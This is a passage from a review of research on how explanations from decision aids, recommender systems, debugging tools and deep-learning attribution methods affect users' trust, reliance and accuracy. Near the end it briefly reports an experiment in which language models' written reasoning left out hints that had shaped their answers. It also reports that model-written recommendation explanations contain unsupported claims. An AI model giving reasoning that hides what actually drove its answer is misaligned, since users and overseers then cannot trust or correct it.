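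| Number of assessments in which the participant... | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| ended with a larger share of wrong diagnoses | 6 | 0 |
| ended with a smaller share of wrong diagnoses | 13 | 16 |
| planned more confident actions than before | 19 | 31 |
| planned less confident actions than before | 10 | 4 |
| rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
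| rated ALARM's model as too simple for the case | 14 | 24 |

The explanations mainly kept people from adding new mistakes (7 against 1, p = 0.03) and did little to remove existing ones. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that probabilities can be counterintuitive, so doctors may not know what to make of the numbers alone but will take them into account if they also see the reasons. The evidence is thin because 13 people produced all 130 assessments and the statistical test treated these as independent. Still, the experiment was about diagnoses and had a sensible comparison group.

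The ALARM study also had a limitation, which its designers acknowledged. To avoid misleading participants, they chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. Any improvement would therefore, in their words, "correspond to enhanced agreement with the computer program's conclusions." A resident who understood ALARM's reasoning and one who was merely impressed by it would have scored the same. The study could not detect overreliance, because ALARM's top-ranked diagnosis was always correct.

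One result suggests that the participants were thinking critically. They found ALARM's model too simple more often when they could see its reasoning, even though the model was the same in both conditions. Suermondt and Cooper called this difference significant, but at p = 0.10 it could easily be chance. They ended by asking whether explanations of misleading advice would create "false confidence in incorrect conclusions" or help users reject them.

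The financial studies had a similar but less obvious problem, which concerns what they counted as accurate. Dhaliwal reported that people who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments. This could be partly because careful people open more explanations, but Mao avoided that objection by comparing two versions of a program, and also found a gain in accuracy.

Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, describe FINALYZER, the program used in this line of research, which they adapted from Dhaliwal's study. It contained the reasoning of six senior financial analysts about a loan application from an invented company. Users rated six aspects of the company's financial health, such as its liquidity and the quality of its management, from 1 to 10. The researchers asked the same six analysts to agree on the "correct" ratings.

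The consensus of experienced analysts is a reasonable standard for judgments about an invented company, because there is no real loan outcome to check them against. But the program's explanations came from those same analysts, so the program could hardly be wrong by this standard, and a user who moved toward its view became more accurate by definition. Nah and Benbasat called the measure "congruence" and used it to assess how persuasive the system was, which seems a better description than accuracy. The accuracy gains that Dhaliwal and Mao reported were probably measured against much the same benchmark.

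This affects how to interpret the differences between novices and experts. Nah and Benbasat found that groups of novices ended up closer to the six analysts than groups of experts did, and also found the system more useful. They concluded that such systems support novices better, and suggested that experts defend their existing opinions partly out of pride. Pride may play a part, but an expert may also have a good reason to disagree with six other experts. In *Intelligent Interface Design*, a field study of a system for diagnosing problems, Lamberti and Wallace (1990) measured employees' speed and accuracy and found firmer evidence that novices gain more. The system improved the performance of low-skill employees more than that of high-skill ones. But they evaluated the system as a whole, so the result does not show how much the explanations contributed.

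### What happened when the advice was wrong

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen showed in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989) that the value of a fallible aid depends heavily on whether users can recognize when the aid is likely to be wrong and when they are. Without that ability, considering the advice and sometimes rejecting it is counterproductive. Suppose a program is right in 80% of cases and its user, working alone, in 70%. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad, and so follows a random half of it, will be right only 75% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the program.

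An explanation could help users recognize wrong advice, for example by showing a doctor that the program has overlooked something, but only if they read it. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people wrong advice, and 36 agreed with it every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, these 36 reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and remembered less of what they had read. Dijkstra concluded that the 36 had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead.

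Dijkstra used the elaboration likelihood model from social psychology, which holds that people can be persuaded by thinking through an argument or by superficial cues, such as the apparent expertise of whoever is making it. A computer seems to have been such a cue. In an earlier experiment with 84 people, reported in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), participants considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules, the form MYCIN's builders had used so that doctors could check the reasoning.

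*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms with a computer's help. Correct advice improved their readings, but on the occasions when the advice was wrong, they were far less accurate than they were without help.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested a different kind of explanation, which told people why an automated aid might make mistakes. Students had the aid's help in deciding whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it err, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had received this explanation. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted."

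The explanation thus reduced underreliance on good aids but led to overreliance on poor ones. Perhaps people find a mistake less alarming when they know its cause. Knowing the general cause would help a student judge a particular slide only if the student could also tell whether it applied there, the ability Lehner and colleagues had identified.

By 2003, there was good reason to doubt that accepting a system's advice was a sign of better judgment. Explanations could increase unwarranted reliance on decision aids, and many people agreed with wrong advice without studying it. Users' opinions were also a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. INSITE's explanations improved diagnoses without making the advice seem more helpful, while Dhaliwal found that feedforward explanations were associated with higher ratings of usefulness but no gain in accuracy. Explanations may still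 have helped people who used good systems, and the INSITE results are modest evidence that they did. To test whether explanations helped people judge advice, researchers had to give people both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and check their decisions against the correct answers. Suermondt and Cooper had pointed toward that experiment in the early 1990s, but it became common only around 2020.

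## What did explaining recommendations do to people's choices?

From about 2000, much of the research on explanations moved to recommender systems, which suggest films, books and other products. Researchers now had a standard that the financial studies had lacked, because a person who has watched a recommended film knows whether they liked it.

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar taste. Suppose Ana has rated 40 films. The program looks for users who rated those films similarly (her "neighbors") and checks how they rated a film she hasn't seen. If her three closest neighbors gave it 5, 4 and 4 stars, the program predicts a little over 4 for Ana. Real systems usually give closer neighbors more weight.

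The method needs no information about the film itself, so its recommendations can be puzzling. The program may recommend a war film to Ana even though she never watches them, and it has no rule about war films to show her. It recommends the film only because certain strangers liked it. She also can't tell whether the prediction depends on three neighbors or three hundred.

### Twenty-one explanations for a film

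In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) looked for ways to explain recommendations on MovieLens, a film recommender at the University of Minnesota. In their first experiment, 78 MovieLens users imagined deciding whether to go to the cinema. Each saw 21 recommendations, presented in different ways, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see the film.

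Recommendations with no explanation averaged about 4.5. The best explanation, at 5.25, was a simple bar chart of how many of the user's neighbors had rated the film good, neutral or bad. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time scored nearly as high, even though it contained no information about the film. Naming a favorite actor or actress also did well on average, but responses varied a lot, presumably because only some people choose films by their actors.

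Several explanations scored lower than no explanation. The lowest score, 3.94, went to showing the film's average rating among all users. Telling people how many neighbors they had and how closely those neighbors' ratings correlated with their own also scored lower than no explanation, as did a complex graph of the neighbors' ratings and similarity. These two explanations based on neighbors included more of what the program had used than the winning bar chart did, so more detail about the computation was no advantage, at least for persuading users.

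The first experiment measured only what people said they would do. In the second, 210 MovieLens users, some of whom had explanations, reported on the films they went to see. Herlocker and colleagues hoped to find that explanations led to better choices, but the results were inconclusive. The data were limited, and people also choose films because of friends, reviews and advertising, which the experiment could not control. Still, 86% of the users who had explanations and answered a final survey wanted them added to the site.

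### Promotion and satisfaction

In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Bilgic and Mooney argued that researchers were wrong to judge explanations by how well they promoted an item, such as a book. They thought it mattered more in the long run whether people still liked the item once they knew it. In their method, a person rates the item from the explanation alone, then tries it and rates it again. The measure is the first rating minus the second, which a good explanation keeps close to zero.

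Here is an invented example with four books, rated from 1 to 5:

| | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Average gap | Average gap, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating after reading the book** | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |
| **Rating from a persuasive explanation** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Rating from a vague explanation** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Rating from an informative explanation** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

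Suppose a customer buys every book that sounds like a 4 or better. With the persuasive explanations, the customer buys all four books and dislikes two of them. With the informative explanations, the customer buys only A and B. With the vague explanations, the customer buys nothing, although the average gap is also zero because the errors cancel out. Researchers therefore also measure the size of each gap regardless of its sign, or the correlation between the first and second ratings.

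Bilgic and Mooney tried this with 34 people and a book recommender called LIBRA, hiding each book's title and author while people read the explanations. They compared three styles of explanation. The neighbor style was a bar chart of similar users' ratings, much like the winner in the MovieLens experiment. The keyword style listed words from the book's description that matched books the user had liked. The influence style listed the user's own earlier ratings that had most affected the recommendation.

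The neighbor explanations led people to overrate the books. People gave an average rating of 4.49 after seeing the bar chart and 3.75 after finding out about the book, and the two ratings were almost uncorrelated. With keyword and influence explanations, the average gap was about zero and the two ratings had a weak positive correlation. The neighbor style, which had been the most persuasive on MovieLens, was therefore the least useful for telling good books from bad ones.

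One weakness of the experiment is that participants read about the books on Amazon instead of reading the books themselves. If those pages made the books sound better than they were, the true gap for bar charts may have been larger than 0.74. But bar charts don't always lead people to overrate things. In a later experiment with digital cameras, people who saw a chart of customer reviews gave the cameras lower ratings than they did after reading the reviews in full. Some were suspicious of charts with only favorable reviews, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good." However, the camera charts covered all reviewers and weren't presented as the ratings of people with similar taste.

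### Seven aims and the trouble with personal explanations

The camera experiment is one of four by Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, published in 2012. They list seven aims that an explanation of a recommendation can have:

- transparency: explaining how the system works
- scrutability: letting users tell the system it is wrong
- trust: increasing users' confidence in the system
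- effectiveness: helping users make good decisions
- persuasiveness: convincing users to try or buy
- efficiency: helping users decide faster
- satisfaction: making the system easier or more enjoyable to use

The list overlaps with the one Buchanan and Shortliffe drew up for expert systems, but Tintarev and Masthoff were much more worried about conflicts between aims. They argued that designers should choose their main aims in advance, because improving an explanation for one aim can make it worse for another. For instance, "It is a funny comedy" may help someone decide whether to watch a film without explaining how a collaborative filter chose it.

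In their experiments, they expected explanations that mentioned features a particular user cared about to be more effective and more satisfying. University staff and students first entered their preferences. One group then saw explanations based on those preferences, such as a camera's zoom for someone who had ranked zoom highly. Another group saw features chosen without regard to their preferences, and a baseline group saw no features, only something like a review chart or a film's place in a popularity ranking. Everyone rated items on a seven-point scale before and after learning more about them, and also rated the explanation. They could decline to rate an item if they had no opinion.

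Tintarev and Masthoff picked the items at random, without a recommendation algorithm, so that people would see explanations for bad items as well as good ones. In the first three experiments, participants learned more by reading Amazon reviews. In the fourth, they watched short films. The results for cameras (47 people) and short films (48 people) were:

| | Baseline | Features, not personalized | Personalized features |
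|---|---|---|---|
| **Cameras: average change in rating** | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| **Cameras: rating of the explanation** | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| **Cameras: no opinion at first** | 23.9% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| **Short films: average change in rating** | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| **Short films: rating of the explanation** | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |
| **Short films: no opinion at first** | 28.9% | 7.0% | 11.4% |

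For cameras, people clearly preferred the personalized explanations to the other feature descriptions, but the personalized ones gave them a less accurate idea of what they would later think of the camera. Almost everyone who saw a personalized explanation felt able to rate the camera. Hearing about the features they had asked for seems to have made people confident enough to judge without making their judgments more accurate. The two earlier film experiments showed the same pattern, although the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

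People mostly underestimated the cameras and films, whichever explanation they saw, so the problem was different from overselling. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personal details lead people to form stronger opinions, which leaves more room for error. Someone may expect to love a film because a favorite actor is in it and then find that the actor has only a minor role.

For the short films, personalized explanations were again no more effective, but people no longer preferred them, probably because many named actors whom nobody recognized, including the voice actors in cartoons. The baseline appeared to be the most accurate, but more than a quarter of the time, people who saw it could not rate the film, and those who did often chose the middle of the scale. A first rating in the middle of a seven-point scale can never be more than three points off, so vague explanations tend to score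 well on this measure, even when it ignores whether that rating was too high or too low. The evidence against personalization is therefore strongest for cameras, and it concerns short, simple descriptions of features.

### Understanding an art recommender

Transparency is supposed to make people trust a system, and that trust is supposed to make them use it. Cramer, Evers and colleagues tested this in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance* (2008), using a program that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. People rated artworks, and the program suggested others that shared properties such as artist, place or theme. This method, called content-based recommendation, is easier to explain than collaborative filtering because the shared properties are the reason for each recommendation.

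Sixty people each used one of three versions of a program that recommended artworks. The first gave no explanation. The second had a "why" link that listed the properties a recommended work shared with works the user had liked. The third showed a percentage for how sure the program was that the user would be interested. Everyone had to pick six artworks for a short presentation about their taste in art.

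People with the "why" link included a median of two recommended works among their six, compared with one for people without explanations. But they did not trust the program significantly more, and they were no more willing to let it choose for them. When asked whether they would rather have the program suggest three prints or pick one themselves from a catalogue in two minutes, 10 of 19 people with explanations chose the program, as did 11 of 22 without. The percentages had no effect on acceptance or trust. They were hard to interpret, and one person liked a work marked 8% sure but disliked another marked 27%.

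The increase from one work to two is weaker evidence than it appears, because Cramer and colleagues excluded participants who had the "why" link but never used it. People who open explanations may also be more interested in the recommendations, and the other groups were not filtered in this way. The finding is less worrying as a sign of persuasion than a similar one about films would be, because people could see the artworks and judge them immediately, and eight weeks later they still found their chosen works interesting.

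The explanations did improve understanding, as people with the "why" link gave more accurate accounts of how the program worked. But among the 21 people whose accounts the researchers scored, perceived understanding did not correlate with actual understanding. In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) report that people's opinion of the program's competence matched its actual competence only when they had explanations. This may help explain why the explanations did not increase trust, since the program had real limitations. For example, it had information about artists and themes, but people often liked a painting for its colors or because it reminded them of their family.

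A few users who liked Asian art also rated it lower than they thought it deserved, because they had learned from the explanations that the program would otherwise recommend too much of it. They couldn't correct the program directly, but researchers later let users of a music recommender do so.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn the same data into fluent prose about a person's taste, and people tend to like the result. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Lubos and colleagues in which 97 people found model-written explanations more trustworthy and satisfying than template-based ones. In the paper's own experiment, 759 people were more inclined to watch a film when the explanation referred to their viewing history than when it was generic.

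According to a survey, *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), most studies of recommendation explanations still measure users' perceptions. Even "effectiveness" is often measured by asking users whether an explanation helps them judge how much they will like a film. Their answers may favor explanations that promote the film. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), 129 people compared explanations that gave only a film's good points with ones that also gave bad points, and rated the purely positive ones higher on every measure, including effectiveness. The films were popular and many participants may already have known them, so the bad points may have added little.

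Model-written explanations can also contain false statements, which was less of a risk when programs filled in templates from their own data. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) compared generated explanations with the evidence they should have been based on. The explanations scored very well on standard measures of similarity to reference explanations, but they often made claims the evidence did not support and left out most of what mattered to the user. Even a true explanation can give the wrong reason. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) found models citing real features of an item that did not match the user's interests. For example, a model might recommend a restaurant to a vegetarian because of its steak.

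Readers can't easily catch these errors because they usually haven't seen the film or the data. *HELM* (2026) reports a gap between experts' ratings of model-written explanations and the explanations' accuracy in automated checks, and warns that users may accept compelling but inaccurate ones. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a lack of factual content affects how people and language models evaluate explanations. In its experiment, a model wrote some of the explanations without any truthful information about the user's preferences or how the recommender worked.

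*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week trial of whether explanations change what people watch on a streaming service with tens of millions of members. Some members saw explanations that had passed a language model's quality checks, and others saw none. Explanations increased viewing of titles that were new to the member by 0.2% and the number of sessions in which members found something to play by 0.3%. These relative increases are tiny for any one person, but the company considers them worthwhile at its scale. The trial measured what members actually played, so it avoids the main weakness of the first MovieLens experiment. However, the paper does not report the second rating that Bilgic and Mooney asked for, so some of the extra viewing could have been of titles that members ended up disliking.

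## Can an explanation help people correct a learning system?

Users who gave Asian art falsely low ratings in the Rijksmuseum recommender understood the program's fault but could not fix it directly. Researchers in human-computer interaction had been thinking about this kind of problem for some years. They usually spoke of making a system "intelligible", and they wanted users to be able to change what it did.

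In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards discussed context-aware systems, which act on what their sensors detect about people and places, such as a building that redirects a person's phone calls as they walk from office to office. No sensor can detect whether a manager trusts an assistant, or whether colleagues at a meeting want to share their notes, so these systems will sometimes guess wrong. Bellotti and Edwards argued that a system should therefore show its users what it has inferred, how it inferred it and what it is doing about it. An ordinary thermostat does some of this by displaying its setting. If the setting is reasonable but the room is still very hot, the user can tell that something is wrong with the air conditioning.

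They also argued that who has control should depend on how doubtful the system's guess is. If the system is nearly always right, it can act first, provided the user can easily correct it. If the guess is significantly doubtful, the system should ask for confirmation, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. They complained that Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect always acted first and was hard to stop. They supported all these arguments with examples rather than an experiment.

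### Asking a program why

Andrew Ko and Brad Myers at Carnegie Mellon University watched programmers at work in Alice, a system for making interactive 3D worlds, and found that half of all errors came from false assumptions made while fixing earlier errors. About two-thirds of the programmers' questions were about why something had *not* happened. Ko and Myers then built a tool that answers such questions, which they described in *Designing the Whyline* (2004).

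One participant in a study of the Whyline, a debugging tool, was making a Pac-Man game. Ellen, as the study calls her, expected Pac-Man to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he didn't. She pressed a "why" button and chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?" from a menu of things that could have happened in the program. The Whyline drew a diagram of only the events that had prevented the shrinking, tracing them back to Pac-Man eating the big dot. Ellen's own code stopped the ghost from chasing him after that. The program was working correctly, and without the diagram she might have spent a long time looking for a mistake that didn't exist.

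People with the Whyline solved the six debugging problems that came up in both groups almost eight times faster than people without it. They also completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six parts in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25. The factor of eight is a rough figure because only five people had the Whyline, the four without it came from an earlier study, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions.

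Myers, Weitzman and colleagues, in *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*, extended the idea to people who don't program. Their software, Crystal, let users of a text editor point at a word and ask why it had changed from "Teh" to "The". Crystal answered in a sentence, opened the right dialog box and outlined the checkbox that controls automatic correction, so the user could switch it off. Twenty people with little or no experience of Word tried six tasks, such as stopping automatic capitalization. The ten who could ask why completed 93% of the tasks, compared with 70% for the other ten. They were also faster on the tasks they finished, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

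Both tools record what a program does as it runs, much as MYCIN did with its history tree. Their answers lead to a line of code or a setting that somebody wrote and the user can change. A program that has learned to sort email from examples has no setting to stop it from putting Bob's messages in the hockey folder.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested explanations answering several kinds of question about a system that inferred its outputs from sensor-like inputs. More than 200 participants saw examples of the system's behavior with automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood it. "Why" explanations gave the conditions behind an output. Contrastive "why not" explanations gave the reason a different output had not occurred. "How to" explanations described what would produce a given output, and "what if" let people try out inputs. "Why" explanations led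 to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. People who received "why not" explanations understood the system less well than those who received "why" explanations, but still performed adequately. Participants did not have to correct the system, so the experiment did not show whether better understanding would have helped them do so.

### Soundness and completeness

A group centered on Oregon State University studied how users could correct a learning system. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) treats the rules that software learns from one user as a kind of program that the user may need to debug. The system explains a prediction, the user corrects the explanation, and the system changes its predictions to match.

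Using explanations to help people correct a learning system proved difficult. *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email sorter that answered "why" questions. Users struggled to work out which words to adjust, and their corrections could make predictions worse. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out seven principles. Three concern the explanation, which should be sound and complete without overwhelming the user.

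Soundness means that everything in the explanation is true of the system, which is close to what researchers in this field call faithfulness. Completeness means that the explanation covers all of the system. If a recommender uses 15 neighbors and shows only five, its explanation is sound but incomplete. If a recommender adds up weighted features but presents its reasoning as a few simple rules, its explanation is unsound.

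The other four principles concern corrections. Users should be able to act on the explanation itself, because people ignore explanations when they can't see the benefit of reading them. They should be able to undo any change. The system should always honor their feedback, since research on learning thermostats found that people are less inclined to keep giving feedback to a system that seems to disregard it. It should also show the effect of every correction, however small, so that users can learn by trying things.

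Some of this advice came from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with a music recommender and 17 people. The program chose artists by finding listeners with similar taste, then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the program had picked each one.

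The most sound explanations showed a sample of the real trees, a less sound version showed one simplified tree, and the least sound showed a single feature. The most complete versions included all 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. The least complete included only five listeners and left out the program's confidence and the flow chart.

In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, three of the four best scores for understanding came from the group whose explanations were both the most sound and the most complete. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overload people. People who saw the real trees but little else were among the worst. They kept going back to the trees and had more unanswered questions. Those who saw a single feature along with the full overview understood the choice of artists best,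 but the three lowest trust ratings came from this group. One of them couldn't see why the program "keeps going back to" loudness, and was right to be suspicious, because the program had used many features.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, but with four or five people in each group, the evidence is only suggestive. Although every participant had a full list of the features the program could use, each at some point wrongly assumed it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. The participants also had no way to correct the recommender. The evidence linking understanding to correction came from an earlier study, in which a human instructor explained a recommender and people who understood it better controlled it better.

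### EluciDebug

The 2015 paper put the principles into a program called EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It uses a naive Bayes classifier. For each folder, the classifier starts with the folder's share of the messages already sorted, then multiplies this by the probability of each word in the new message, given that folder. The folder with the larger product wins. The probability of a word *w* in folder *c* is

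P(*w* | *c*) = (*F* + *p*) / (total of *F* + *p* over all words the classifier uses)

where *F* is how often the word has appeared in that folder. The extra count *p* is normally 1, so that a word the folder has never contained doesn't turn the whole product into zero. EluciDebug also uses *p* for corrections. Raising it has the same effect as having seen the word more often in that folder.

In an invented example, the classifier uses only four words, "rink", "tickets", "team" and "season", and has five sorted messages in each folder. The hockey messages contain "rink" once, "tickets" once and the other two words 14 times. The baseball messages contain "tickets" five times, the other two words 11 times and "rink" never. Each folder's total is 16, or 20 with the extra counts. A new message offers tickets at the rink, using "tickets" and "rink" once each.

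| | Hockey, before | Baseball, before | Hockey, after | Baseball, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"rink"** | 2/20 = 0.10 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 7/25 = 0.28 | 0.05 |
| **"tickets"** | 2/20 = 0.10 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 2/25 = 0.08 | 0.30 |
| **Product** | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.0224 | 0.015 |
| **Probability of the folder** | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

At first the program chooses baseball. EluciDebug explains this with a cloud of the message's words, where a word's color shows which folder it favors and its size shows how strongly. "Tickets" is three times as likely in baseball, so it appears larger than "rink", which is twice as likely in hockey. The user can see the problem, because baseball teams don't play at a rink. In a separate chart of important words, the user drags the hockey bar for "rink" upward, which raises *p* from 1 to 6 and moves the message to hockey.

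The user could instead have moved the message to the hockey folder and let the classifier learn from it, but that would not have specified the reason for the correction, as editing the word "rink" does. In this example, moving the message would also have made hockey about 60% likely, but the classifier would have counted "tickets" as a sign of hockey too. For a later message in which "tickets" was the only word the classifier used, the predicted probability of baseball would then be 65%, compared with 79% after the correction to "rink".

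Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The program started with five hockey messages, five baseball messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full version, while the other 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only sort messages. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every message on a topic and includes no others.

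| Average per person | Full version | Sorting only |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages sorted** | 47 | 182 |
| **Understanding, out of 24** | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| **Accuracy with the words used in the session** | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| **Accuracy with all words in the sorted messages** | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the full version also added about 35 words, removed eight and changed the importance of others 18 times. Each of their actions in the session improved the classifier about twice as much as each action by the other group. They liked their version somewhat better and did not find it more work.

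The last row of the table complicates this success. During the session, the sorting-only classifier used 10 words, which the program selected automatically, whereas text classifiers often use nearly all the available words. When the researchers recalculated the results with all the words, the people who had only sorted messages did better because they had supplied almost four times as many examples, but they never did better for the same number of actions. Explanatory debugging therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label, as when someone wants a folder for the office hockey pool but may not have enough messages to train it before the season ends.

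The gain in understanding is also less clear than it looks. In the test, participants saw three short messages the software had supposedly learned from and had to explain why it would classify other messages as it did. The full-version group could also consult a chart of important words while answering. They did much better on words with no obvious connection to a topic (6.8 points out of 8, against 2.8), which is exactly where such a chart would help. Few people in either group realized that folder size affects the prediction, even though EluciDebug's explanations always displayed that size.

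One group had both explanations and the ability to edit words, and the other had neither, so the experiment shows only that the combination helped. Participants might have done nearly as well with an editable word list and no explanation of individual predictions. Participants who understood the classifier better did tend to end up with a more accurate one, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

### Models with millions of parameters

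Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes for EluciDebug because users could follow it and the program could apply their corrections immediately. They left open whether other models would be suitable. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced the explanation method LIME in 2016, noted that EluciDebug shared many of their goals but dealt with "an already interpretable model".

In EluciDebug, the bar for "rink" corresponds directly to a number in the classifier. A deep network has no single number for "rink", because a word's effect depends on the words around it and on calculations in many layers. Developers can explain such a network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, but Kulesza and colleagues point out that this makes the explanation less sound. Editing the tree also changes only the explanation, so a further procedure has to change the network to match, ideally without disturbing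 anything else. If the explanation instead shows only the 10 most important features out of 10,000, the mistake may lie in the ones left out.

Language models seem to offer a way around this, because users can read a model's written reasoning, point out a bad step in ordinary language and get a new answer. But Stumpf, who worked on EluciDebug, asks in the lecture slides *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)* whether such reasoning shows what is actually happening in the model. Anthropic's experiment with misleading hints gives reason to doubt it, since the models' reasoning often omitted hints that had influenced their answers. A user who corrects the stated reason may therefore get better text without fixing the actual cause of the error.

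A correction typed into a chat also normally becomes part of the model's input and does not change its parameters. This makes it easy to undo, as the principles require, but the model may not follow it, and it may have no effect on the next conversation unless the system saves it. A fair test would compare people who correct a model's reasons with people who spend the same effort only marking its answers right or wrong, and would then check the model on new cases.

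If users can't change a model, they may not want its explanations. Kulesza and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bunt and colleagues, which found that people had very little interest in any kind of explanation from everyday systems whose reasoning they couldn't directly control.

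## Why did deep learning bring so many new explanation methods?

MYCIN could answer WHY because its builders had written rules that the program could translate into English. A deep network has no such rules. It passes its input through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and typically outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A program could print every step in order, like a rule trace, and the printout would be faithful, but it would run to millions of lines, none of which would refer to fur, fever or anything else a person could check. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) points out that the weights and activations (the units' outputs) of a large model mean nothing to most people until somebody turns them into a picture or a summary.

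The phrase "explainable AI" is older than this problem. It comes from *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which used it for part of a game that trained US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, then replays the mission, clicks on a soldier and picks from a menu of questions about the platoon, such as what its mission is. The program answers by filling in sentence templates from a log. It had the same limitation as MYCIN. It could report that a platoon would secure a building's perimeter before the assault, but not why the order mattered. The developers removed explanations of what smaller units were doing, partly because these revealed behavior that did not match Army doctrine. An Army study of the game's training value did not report on the explanations.

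The soldiers followed tasks that programmers had written by hand. In 2012 a deep network with no hand-written rules won the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports these figures and states that there was still "little insight" into how such networks achieve their results.

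Researchers had to decide what an explanation of such a network should tell people, and they made different choices. Most of the new methods produce a feature attribution, which is a score for each input feature saying how much it contributed to one output. They differ in what they mean by "contributed". (Some researchers rejected the whole approach and argued for models simple enough to read.)

### Saliency maps

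Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels most affect the score a network gives to a class such as "dog". They started from a case in which the answer is obvious, a linear model:

*S*(*I*) = *w* · *I* + *b*

Here *I* is the list of pixel values, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A pixel with a large weight has a large effect on the score *S*. A deep network's score is not linear, but a curve looks almost straight from close up, so the same formula is approximately right for images very similar to a given image *I*₀. The weights are then the derivatives of the score at that image:

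*w* = ∂*S*/∂*I*, taken at *I*₀

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the derivative for that pixel is 3. A saliency map is a picture of these derivatives, with brighter pixels for larger derivatives, whether positive or negative. In a color image, each pixel has three derivatives, and the map uses the largest. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes them all in a single pass, so the maps are quick to make.

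The bright areas often fell on the object, although the network had learned only from labels for whole images. Simonyan and colleagues built a method for locating objects from these maps and entered it in a 2013 competition. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from images with the objects' locations marked.

But a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. If a network's "dog" score has leveled off because the evidence is so strong, darkening one pixel slightly changes almost nothing, and the dog's own pixels can look unimportant. Integrated Gradients tries to correct this by averaging the derivatives over a series of images from a blank "baseline" to the real image, then multiplying each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the real image and the baseline. Grad-CAM uses the derivatives of the class score with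 respect to the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map of the regions that favor the class.

### LIME

All these methods need access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. To explain one prediction, it takes four steps:

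1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed or grayed out, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the model's outputs from which parts are present, paying most attention to the copies with large weights.

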